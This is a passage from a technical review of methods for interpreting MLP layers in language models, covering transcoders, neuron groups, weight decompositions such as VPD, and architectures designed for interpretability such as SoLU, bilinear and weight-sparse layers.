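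Neurons also have less consistent meanings outside their strongest activations. In one test, a language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit another passage belonged to. It did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when the passages came only from the top activations, but its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons when they came from the whole range. Bricken and colleagues found the same weakness in 2023, and it will affect any circuit that includes moderately active neurons.

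Another problem is that single neurons are a poorer guide in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most a third of the features in the first third of every model's layers. In the last third, they made up at least 40% in every model but one, where they made up about 38%. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' earlier finding that the phrase neurons with the most mixed meanings were in early layers.

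### The price of keeping only a few neurons

A circuit is easier to read if only a few neurons are active, but the layer's other neurons also affect its output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B and set the others to zero, the squared error was larger than the variance of the MLP's output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

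They fixed part of this with a trained linear map. If $S$ is the set of neurons kept, the corrected output is

$$\hat y = W \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + b = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,(W v_i) + b .$$

As the second form shows, the correction leaves the activations unchanged but gives every neuron a new output vector, $W v_i$, so the resulting units are no longer quite the model's own neurons. The correction kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's than a transcoder did, but its reconstruction error was still substantially higher.

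Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. They may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons because the team trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, while a standard transcoder is trained only to match the layer's output. It would be fairer to give the transcoder the same extra training.

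### Groups of neurons

Even when no neuron has a clear meaning, a small group of neurons might. In one example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". It had no single neuron for "red" in layer 22 and used three polysemantic ones instead. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons, and some of these features responded only to "red".

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, search for such groups directly. They record the activations of a layer's neurons on many tokens and put them in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two smaller matrices such that

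$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, defined by its weights on the neurons. Each column of $Y$ gives how much of each feature is present at one token. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because the amounts in $Y$ can't be negative but the weights in $Z$ can. The algorithm updates $Z$ and $Y$ in turn to reduce the squared error, and keeps only the largest weights in each feature so that each feature involves few neurons.

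Suppose a layer has three neurons and two features, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). The activations (3, 2, −1) are then two parts of the first feature and one part of the second. The first neuron is in both features, so its activation of 3 is ambiguous alone, but the activations of all three neurons together determine how much of each feature is present. These amounts can't be negative, so one feature can't cancel another by being subtracted, and the features tend to look like separate parts as a result. Multiplying a feature by the layer's output weights gives its direction in the residual stream.

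Shafran and colleagues compared 100 of these features with 100 random SAE features in each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their features detected the concepts in their descriptions about as well as the SAE features. They were better for steering, which means amplifying a feature while the model continues a neutral prompt and checking whether the text moves towards the concept. They often did as well as directions computed from labelled examples of the concept. The SAEs had thousands of features, though, so a random sample probably included many narrow ones, which may be harder to steer with than the broad patterns that a set of only 100 captures. A fairer comparison, with an SAE of the same size trained on the same activations, also favoured their features.

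The method also shows how related features share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised the "Sunday" logit by 2.6 and lowered those of the other six days. The separation between days wasn't complete, since Thursday's own neurons also raised "Wednesday" slightly. But the results suggest that some neurons look polysemantic because they represent a general idea that several specific features have in common. This could also explain feature splitting, where a larger dictionary separates "weekday" into individual days, since the model itself builds the days from shared and separate neurons.

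Like an SAE on neuron activations, this factorisation uses activations from after the nonlinearity, so it shows which neurons work together but not how the input activates them. It is also unproven at scale. Shafran and colleagues tried fewer than 500 features per layer, while the transcoders above have tens or hundreds of thousands. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs are still limited.

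## Can the weights of an MLP be decomposed directly?

Transcoder features and groups of neurons both describe activations, which change with every token. The weights that produce these activations stay fixed, so an explanation of the weights might cover all inputs at once and show what to change to edit the model. The most developed method for decomposing weights, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), split a small language model into about 10,000 simple parts, of which 205 are needed for a typical token. Many of the parts have a recognisable function, but they don't fully pass the method's own test, and nobody has yet explained how they interact at the neurons.

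### Singular value decomposition

The standard way to break up a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes an MLP layer's input matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, p_i\, q_i^{\top},$$

where the $q_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the $p_i$ are too, and the $s_i$ are positive numbers. Each term is a rank-one matrix with a simple function. It measures how far the residual stream points along $q_i$ and adds a multiple of $p_i$ to the neurons' inputs. Anyone can compute the terms from the weights without running the model on any text.

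Millidge and Black (2022), in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, projected such vectors from GPT-2 onto the vocabulary and found that the top-scoring words for many of them formed recognisable groups. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, list this among early methods that gave only limited interpretability. There may be two mathematical reasons for this limit.

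The first is that SVD can't produce more parts than the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. A layer that reads features in superposition needs more directions than that, and they can't all be perpendicular. For example, suppose three neurons have the input weights from the earlier triangle, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. SVD returns only two directions. Both have the same singular value, so any perpendicular pair is equally valid, and no such pair can include more than one of the three features.

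SVD also ignores the nonlinearity. Suppose two ReLU neurons have input weights of equal length, less than 90 degrees apart. The first singular part raises both neurons' inputs equally, and the second raises one and lowers the other. If an input should give the neurons 1 and 0, the parts contribute (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Passing each part through the ReLU separately gives a total of (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), so the parts don't act independently. A dead neuron with large weights would also have a strong influence on the singular vectors, although it has no effect on the model. (Bilinear MLPs, which the next section describes, avoid this problem by leaving out the nonlinearity.)

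### Input and output weights of gated neurons

Each neuron already pairs the directions it reads with a direction it writes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared these directions using cosine similarity.

A SwiGLU neuron adds $\text{Swish}(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)\,v$ to the residual stream. Suppose the Swish factor is 0.2 and $v = u$, with length 1. If the stream's component along $u$ is 0.5, the neuron changes it to 0.6, and if it is −0.5, to −0.6, so the neuron strengthens the component in both cases. If $v = -u$ instead, the neuron weakens it, from 0.5 to 0.4 or from −0.5 to −0.4.

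Gerstner and Schütze call these enrichment and depletion neurons. They found that enrichment neurons dominate in the early and middle layers, while later layers tend towards depletion. They connect enrichment with the early stage of factual recall, in which MLP layers add properties to a subject's representation. This connection is plausible, but cosine similarity can show that a neuron amplifies a direction without showing what the direction means. The method also examines one neuron at a time, so it would miss a computation that many neurons share.

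### From whole models to rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights. It chooses the parts by their effect on the model's output, which takes the nonlinearities into account, and the parts don't have to be perpendicular. The assumption is that a model uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. If we can find such parts, and the model uses only a few of them on each input, they are good candidates for the mechanisms it learned.

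*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was a complete set of weights for the model, so 100 parts took 100 times the model's memory. For each input, the method used derivatives to estimate how much each part mattered and kept a fixed number of the most important ones.

Derivatives can be misleading here. Suppose one part adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 2. Removing the second part would turn the neuron on, but because the neuron is off, its derivative is zero and neither part seems to matter.

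In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) removed parts of the weights instead of using derivatives. Their method trains a function to predict each part's causal importance on a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). It then removes random amounts of the less important parts and checks whether the output changes. To save memory, it limits each part to a rank-one piece of a single matrix, so researchers have to group parts afterwards to recover a mechanism that spans several matrices. Bushnaq et al. tested the method on the toy models from the earlier work.

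### How VPD works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c p_c\, q_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each part reads along $q_c$ and writes along $p_c$, as in SVD, but the directions needn't be perpendicular and there can be more parts than dimensions. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the parts miss. To test the parts at a given token, VPD multiplies each one by a mask

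$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

where $g_c$ is the part's causal importance at that token. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1 and the part stays. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The remainder always counts as removable. The model then runs with the masked weights and its own neurons, attention and normalisation, so VPD never has to approximate a nonlinearity.

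A separate transformer predicts the causal importances from the model's activations. According to the dimensions in the paper, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It doesn't produce any of the model's output, but the rule for when a part is needed comes from this network, which nobody has interpreted.

VPD chooses the values $r_c$ in two ways. For random masks, it draws each value uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, an optimiser searches for the values that change the model's output most. This search is VPD's main addition to the stochastic method.

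### Why every combination must be removable

Removing all the unneeded parts at once is too weak a test, because they may cancel each other out. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, and a decomposition splits it into parts of 2, 2 and −2. It treats only the first part as needed on one text, only the second as needed on another, and the third as never needed. The parts add up to the correct weight, and removing the unneeded parts on either text still leaves a weight of 2, because the removed parts are 2 and −2. But the decomposition uses a different part for each text, although the layer does the same thing on both.

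On the first text, the second and third parts cancel, so removing both or neither leaves the weight at 2. Removing only the third part gives 4, and removing only the second gives 0. A method that requires every unneeded part to be removable by itself must therefore count both as needed, which makes the decomposition less sparse than one with the single part 2.

In this example, random masks would give the right weight on average but typically miss it by about 0.67, while an adversarial mask could miss it by 2. The difference is much larger with thousands of parts, because random errors mostly cancel and random sampling almost never finds the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they used adversarial masks to attack decompositions trained without them, the decompositions could do worse than random guessing.

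If the parts pass this test, explanations of single texts can also combine into more general ones. The parts needed for one text, together with those needed for another, should work on both texts.

### The five loss terms

VPD's training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
| --- | --- |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under random masks |
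| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under adversarial masks |
| Importance | The number of parts needed at each token |
| Frequency | Parts needed at many different tokens |
| Remainder | The size of $\Delta$ |

The first two terms measure the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For the next two, let $s_c = \sum_t g_{t,c}^{\gamma}$ be the total importance of part $c$ over all tokens $t$ in a batch. The exponent $\gamma$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the sum gets closer to a plain count. The importance and frequency terms are then, up to a constant,

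$$\sum_c s_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) .$$

The frequency term encourages splitting a rank-one part that contains two unrelated mechanisms, such as one for positive values of $q_c \cdot x$ and one for negative values. Suppose such a part is needed at 100 tokens, and splitting it would give two parts needed at 50 tokens each. The split would leave the importance term at 100 but lower the frequency term from 666 to 567, so only the frequency term favors it.

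Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident in their choice of losses. In particular, there is no generally accepted measure of how simple a part is, and the frequency term deals with only one known way in which rank-one parts can be too complicated.

### A model in 9,972 parts

The team trained a 67-million-parameter model with four layers, each with a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 GELU neurons. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings, which account for more than half of the parameters. Of the 38,912 parts available, 9,972 were still in use after training. Each token needed 205 of these on average, or about 2%.

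The table shows the model's loss on held-out text with different parts kept. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Weights kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
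| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase of 0.23 returns the model to the performance it had after only 12% of its training. The third and fourth rows show that the model performs better with random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts than with none, so those parts still do something useful.

VPD seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects SAEs and transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count uses a stricter definition than the one that gave 9,972. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

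A second test is less convincing. For 57% of the features in a small transcoder, a larger one had more than one feature with a similar output direction, compared with 2.7% of VPD's parts. But VPD's parts differ more between training runs than ordinary transcoder features do, so many of them may have had no match.

### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than either transcoders or cross-layer transcoders did for the same number of active units. This result also held when they adjusted for VPD's use of two matrices per layer, and when they counted active parameters instead of units.

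This comparison favours VPD because its training loss measures the model's final output, while an ordinary transcoder learns only to match a layer's output. The team therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. They did this under two conditions. In the "clean" condition, each transcoder received the original model's residual stream. In the "propagated" condition, it received a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They then tested every transcoder under both conditions. The table shows the increase in loss for separate transcoders at each layer:

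| Method | Clean test | Propagated test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on propagated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

When trained with the same objective, transcoders can match or beat VPD under the condition they were trained for, but they do badly under the other one. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each MLP layer does. That would be a clear failure of mechanistic faithfulness, since faithful copies would work about equally well in both tests.

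VPD's stability is weaker evidence that its own parts are faithful. Its training masks random subsets of the matrices, so it was trained under conditions similar to both tests. It also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. Transcoders trained to replace one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when used singly and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place, which is worse than VPD but far from a collapse.

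VPD's parts are about as interpretable as the features of ordinary transcoders. In an "intruder" test, a language model was given several examples on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to identify the inactive one. VPD's parts scored competitively once the team ignored importances below 0.1.

### What the MLP parts respond to

An MLP layer has two kinds of parts. Parts of the input matrix read the residual stream and write to the neurons' inputs, while parts of the output matrix read a pattern of neuron activations and write to the stream. Some have clear functions:

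- An input part in the third layer is needed mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is needed on the first "like" but not the second.
- An output part in the same layer is needed when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other cases.
- Output parts in the third and fourth layers help to close angle brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing both parts lowers this to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing symbols instead.

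Not every part is this specific. One output part in the first layer is needed for female names and text about women, but also for text in a range of other contexts, many of them scientific.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how parts work together. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that still produces this answer when everything else is removed, and found six, four of them in MLP layers. These parts form two paths. One carries forward to the next position the information that the princess is female, and the other predicts a pronoun after a verb. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" is 0.895.

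The six parts do not explain the prediction by themselves, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which other parts to leave on. A more robust circuit needed 150 parts, and an adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six-part circuit beats the full model because it leaves out everything that favours other answers, along with whatever normally suppresses them. The same warning applies to any circuit that researchers test only by ablating everything outside it at once.

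### Editing emoticons by hand

If a part has one function, changing it should change that function and little else. Six output parts in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of these parts with one that strongly raises the logit of "o". The edited model completes emoticons as surprised faces.

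This is a rank-one change to an MLP's output weights, as in ROME. But ROME uses the activations for one subject to compute the direction to read, while here the decomposition had already found it.

For comparison, the team trained low-rank updates (LoRAs) to the same matrix. Compared with the manual edit, a LoRA trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change in the text around emoticons but more in text generally. A LoRA trained on 947 examples caused less in both. But the LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition, because the team used the emoticon part to find the training examples. The team describes the case as cherry-picked, since the model had several parts dedicated to emoticons. The experiment shows that a part's label can be accurate enough to guide an edit, but not that editing parts is better than ordinary training.

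### How well the parts hold up

VPD's definition requires the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, and the parts don't meet this standard. The more steps the adversary takes to search for a harmful combination, the more the model's predictions diverge from the original's:

| Steps | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

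Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is much worse than a uniform guess. The adversary produces this result by removing only parts that VPD classifies as unnecessary.

Complete robustness is too much to expect, though. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones raises it to about 50. The inactive parts would then seem important even though they contribute only the interference that superposition makes unavoidable. To limit this, the test applies the same masks to a whole batch of texts, so the adversary can't easily exploit the noise in any one text. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think substantially more is achievable.

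The parts also depend on the random initialization. Between training runs, the average cosine similarity between a part and its closest match was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. For ordinary per-layer transcoders it was 0.81, although transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower than VPD. The VPD paper suggests that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, it would be harder to say which mechanisms the model really has.

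The largest gap is in handling the nonlinearity, which made MLP layers hard to interpret in the first place. VPD leaves the neurons in place, and several input parts can still add to the same neuron's input. Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits using derivatives, which hold only near one input and don't show how the parts combine. In a preliminary measurement, most pairs of input parts in the first layer overlapped little at the neurons, but a few parts overlapped with almost all the others. This suggests the interactions may be manageable, though nobody has yet worked them out.

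### Larger models

The decomposed model is far smaller than current language models. Cao and colleagues tested VPD on single matrices from three larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). On an MLP output matrix from Gemma 2 2B, judges in the intruder test were right 20% of the time for VPD's parts, which is chance level, and 62% for ASPD's. VPD's parts also overlapped much more than ASPD's in the tokens on which they were active.

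The result suggests that VPD won't transfer easily to larger models, but it isn't conclusive, because VPD needs careful tuning and a rival ran the test. The training was also shorter, at 2 billion tokens, and covered one matrix at a time.

ASPD works more like an SAE. It learns sparse features of the residual stream and pairs each one with a rank-one part that is on only when the feature is active. If $f_c$ is the feature's activation, the matrix's output is approximately

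$$\hat y = \sum_{c\,:\,f_c > 0} p_c\,(q_c \cdot x) .$$

The training loss compares this directly with the original matrix's output, so the signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. That makes training practical in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation.

However, ASPD drops the requirements that set VPD apart from a transcoder. Its parts needn't add up to the original weights, and it isn't trained to ensure that inactive parts can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding loss terms for these requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Without them, training doesn't rule out invented parts like the 2, 2 and −2 above, so a high interpretability score doesn't establish that the parts are the model's own.

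## Can MLP layers be designed to be easier to interpret?

All the methods described so far start from a trained model. Researchers could instead choose an architecture whose MLP layers are easier to understand from the start. Designs that perform about as well as ordinary MLPs have made only part of the layer's computation interpretable. The design with the clearest circuits needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model.

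### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function to discourage polysemantic neurons. The usual GELU is close to $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7z)$, which each neuron computes independently. Their replacement, SoLU, uses a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(z) = z * \text{softmax}(z),$$

where $z$ is the vector of the neurons' inputs and $*$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With four neurons, it has these effects:

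| Input | Output |
| --- | --- |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A feature with its own neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore favour giving each important feature its own neuron.

Three members of the team judged neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of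 60. The team didn't know why the improvement was smaller, but larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation straight after the activation function removed this penalty at every size, and training slowed by less than 1%. Unfortunately, the normalisation also undoes part of what SoLU is for. It rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

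$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(z)) = \text{LN}(z * e^{z}).$$

A feature spread over many neurons can therefore barely show in the activations that researchers examine but still have a large effect after the rescaling. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, the weaker activations were much more often unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the loss and recovery of performance, which the team took as moderate evidence for superposition.

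Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability, because a neuron's strongest activations don't reveal much about its weaker ones. SoLU may have moved a neuron's other meanings into its weaker activations, which the judges didn't examine. SoLU still helped the team interpret the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. They found neurons for words in a particular language in that layer and other early ones, such as separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

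### Removing the nonlinearity

SoLU doesn't help with path expansion, which fails because a neuron's nonlinearity mixes its inputs. A bilinear MLP removes that nonlinearity from a gated layer and keeps only the product:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i (g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

Sharkey (2023) showed in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that path expansion works again when the MLP layers are bilinear, because a product of two sums is a sum of products. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, the MLP's input is a sum of 13 terms, one from the embedding and one from each head. A neuron's activation is therefore a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 products, one for each pair of paths. For "keep at", the direct path carries "at" and a head's path carries "keep", and the product of the two detects the combination. With the attention patterns fixed, everything else in these terms comes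 from the weights.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, went further and combined the neurons. Choose a direction $r$ in the layer's output, such as the unembedding vector of a token. The output along $r$ is a quadratic form in the input:

$$r \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = x^{\top} Q\, x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12 \sum_i (r \cdot v_i)\,(g_i u_i^{\top} + u_i g_i^{\top}).$$

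$Q$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_k$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and

$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (q_k \cdot x)^2 .$$

This is exact, and each term depends on the input along only one direction. The gated neuron from the first section, without its nonlinearity, gives the simplest example. Its activation is $x_1 x_2$, so

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

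The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. If both features are 1, the first square contributes 1 and the second 0. If only one is present, the squares contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel, and they still cancel if that feature has triple strength. The AND is now a quarter of the square of the features' sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference. However, the input (−1, −1) also gives 1, because a quadratic form has the same value for an input and its negative. Adding biases removes this limitation.

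For a single neuron whose input vectors $g$ and $u$ have equal length, the eigenvectors point along $g + u$ and $g - u$, the directions that Shabalin and Piotrowski use to split gated neurons in two. With thousands of neurons, each eigenvector can capture a pattern that many neurons share.

### Digits and negations

Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit barely changed accuracy. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

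The eigenvectors also exposed mistakes. In a network trained without regularisation, some were concentrated on edge pixels that are almost never part of a digit. Without running the network on any input, the researchers used these eigenvectors to build a pattern by hand that made it misclassify images.

In an existing puzzle, people had to work out the rule a classifier had learned, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, a single eigenvector contained the answer. However, a quadratic layer is unusually well suited to this rule because it gives the same output for an input and its opposite.

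In a 6-layer language model trained on children's stories, the team examined an SAE feature that is active on words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions form an AND between negation and negative sentiment, so "not" followed by an expected "bad" shifts the prediction towards "good". Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest, and an estimate based on them alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers cherry-picked this example, but they also tested SAE features in general, in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on text where the feature was active, though a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

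The result also depends on how much the SAE is trained. With 16 times as much training, the average correlation in one layer rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The analysis has to start from a meaningful output direction, which in a deep model usually comes from an SAE, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone. Like singular vectors, the eigenvectors for one output are perpendicular to each other, so they may be unable to match features in superposition.

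Bilinear layers cost little. In a 30-million-parameter model, SwiGLU reached the bilinear version's final loss with 6% less data, but the two were practically equal after the same training time. The team also converted TinyLlama, a finished model with 1.1 billion parameters, by fine-tuning it while gradually changing

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0$, where it is just $z/2$. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. This is the largest bilinear model in the study, but the eigenvector results come from the smaller ones.

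### Removing most of the connections

Bilinear layers remove the nonlinearity, but each neuron still connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, lowering the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few stream coordinates, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

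The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

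The quotation-mark circuit has 9 connections and includes two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the circuit's two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think one could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

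Other circuits were messier. A model decides whether to close one list or two by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers' main account of this circuit leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels, with 1,217 connections between them. Still, the researchers correctly predicted from it that the model would close too few brackets when a list is very long, because a long list dilutes the average. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

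Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its loss and its circuits. However, the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

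*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in weight-sparse models, including one from Gao and colleagues. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are individually interpretable, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70M, a dense model. The figure for nonzero weights is the most informative because zeros are trivially interpretable, and counting them would make almost any sparse model look good.

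### Experts with a single neuron

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a cheaper way, since they use only some of their weights for each token. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank every expert to one neuron and removed its nonlinearity. If $S(x)$ is the set of neurons that the router selects, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i ,$$

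where $g_i(x)$ is now a single number, the weight the router gives to neuron $i$. (The full layer adds up several such sums, each with 8 selected neurons.) To choose among $n$ neurons, the router computes two lists of $\sqrt{n}$ scores and gives each neuron one pair of scores. A layer with a million neurons needs only 2,000 scores.

Once the router's weights are fixed, the layer is linear, like an attention head with a fixed pattern. Only a few of these weights are nonzero, so there is less to explain than with the thousands of switches in a ReLU layer. We still have to explain why the router selected those weights.

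Schug trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on four compute budgets, the largest being $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. At equal compute, the new layer was competitive with or better than standard MLPs, SwiGLU and two mixture-of-experts designs. Adding a nonlinearity to the neurons made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse:

| Version | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
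| --- | --- |
| Linear neurons | 18.2 |
| With Swish | 20.6 |
| With GELU | 20.8 |
| With ReLU | 21.1 |

Selecting the neurons apparently provides all the nonlinearity the layer needs. However, these budgets are small for language models. Equal compute also doesn't mean equal training time, because current hardware is much better at dense calculations.

The interpretability results come from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug compared tokens by the router weights they received. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for a character's name were mostly other names, but "wore" had no close matches. Activation patterns in an ordinary MLP might form similar groups, so these results don't yet show that the new layer is easier to interpret.

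To study factual recall, Schug used pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories usually continue with "slow". He replaced the router weights for one noun with those for another, rather than ablating neurons, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. The effects were moderate, and larger at the noun than at "was", which agrees with the evidence from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that a model retrieves a subject's properties at the subject. Replacing the weights in layer 2 had the largest effect of any single layer, but replacing them in all four layers had a much larger effect, so no single layer holds the association.

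### Neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts models

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models have larger experts with nonlinear neurons. Developers adopted them for efficiency, but they may also be easier to interpret. Schug cites a finding by Herbst and colleagues that neurons become less polysemantic as a smaller share of the experts is active. This is consistent with the results of Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair test, in which a mixture-of-experts model did far better than dense ones.

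Besides the larger number of neurons, the router may help by separating unrelated features, since two neurons in different experts can interfere only when both experts run. Gao and colleagues make a similar suggestion and would like to combine expert sparsity with sparse weights. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet. A model with more readable neurons also isn't necessarily simpler, because routing can move some of the computation into attention, as it did in small models trained to add.

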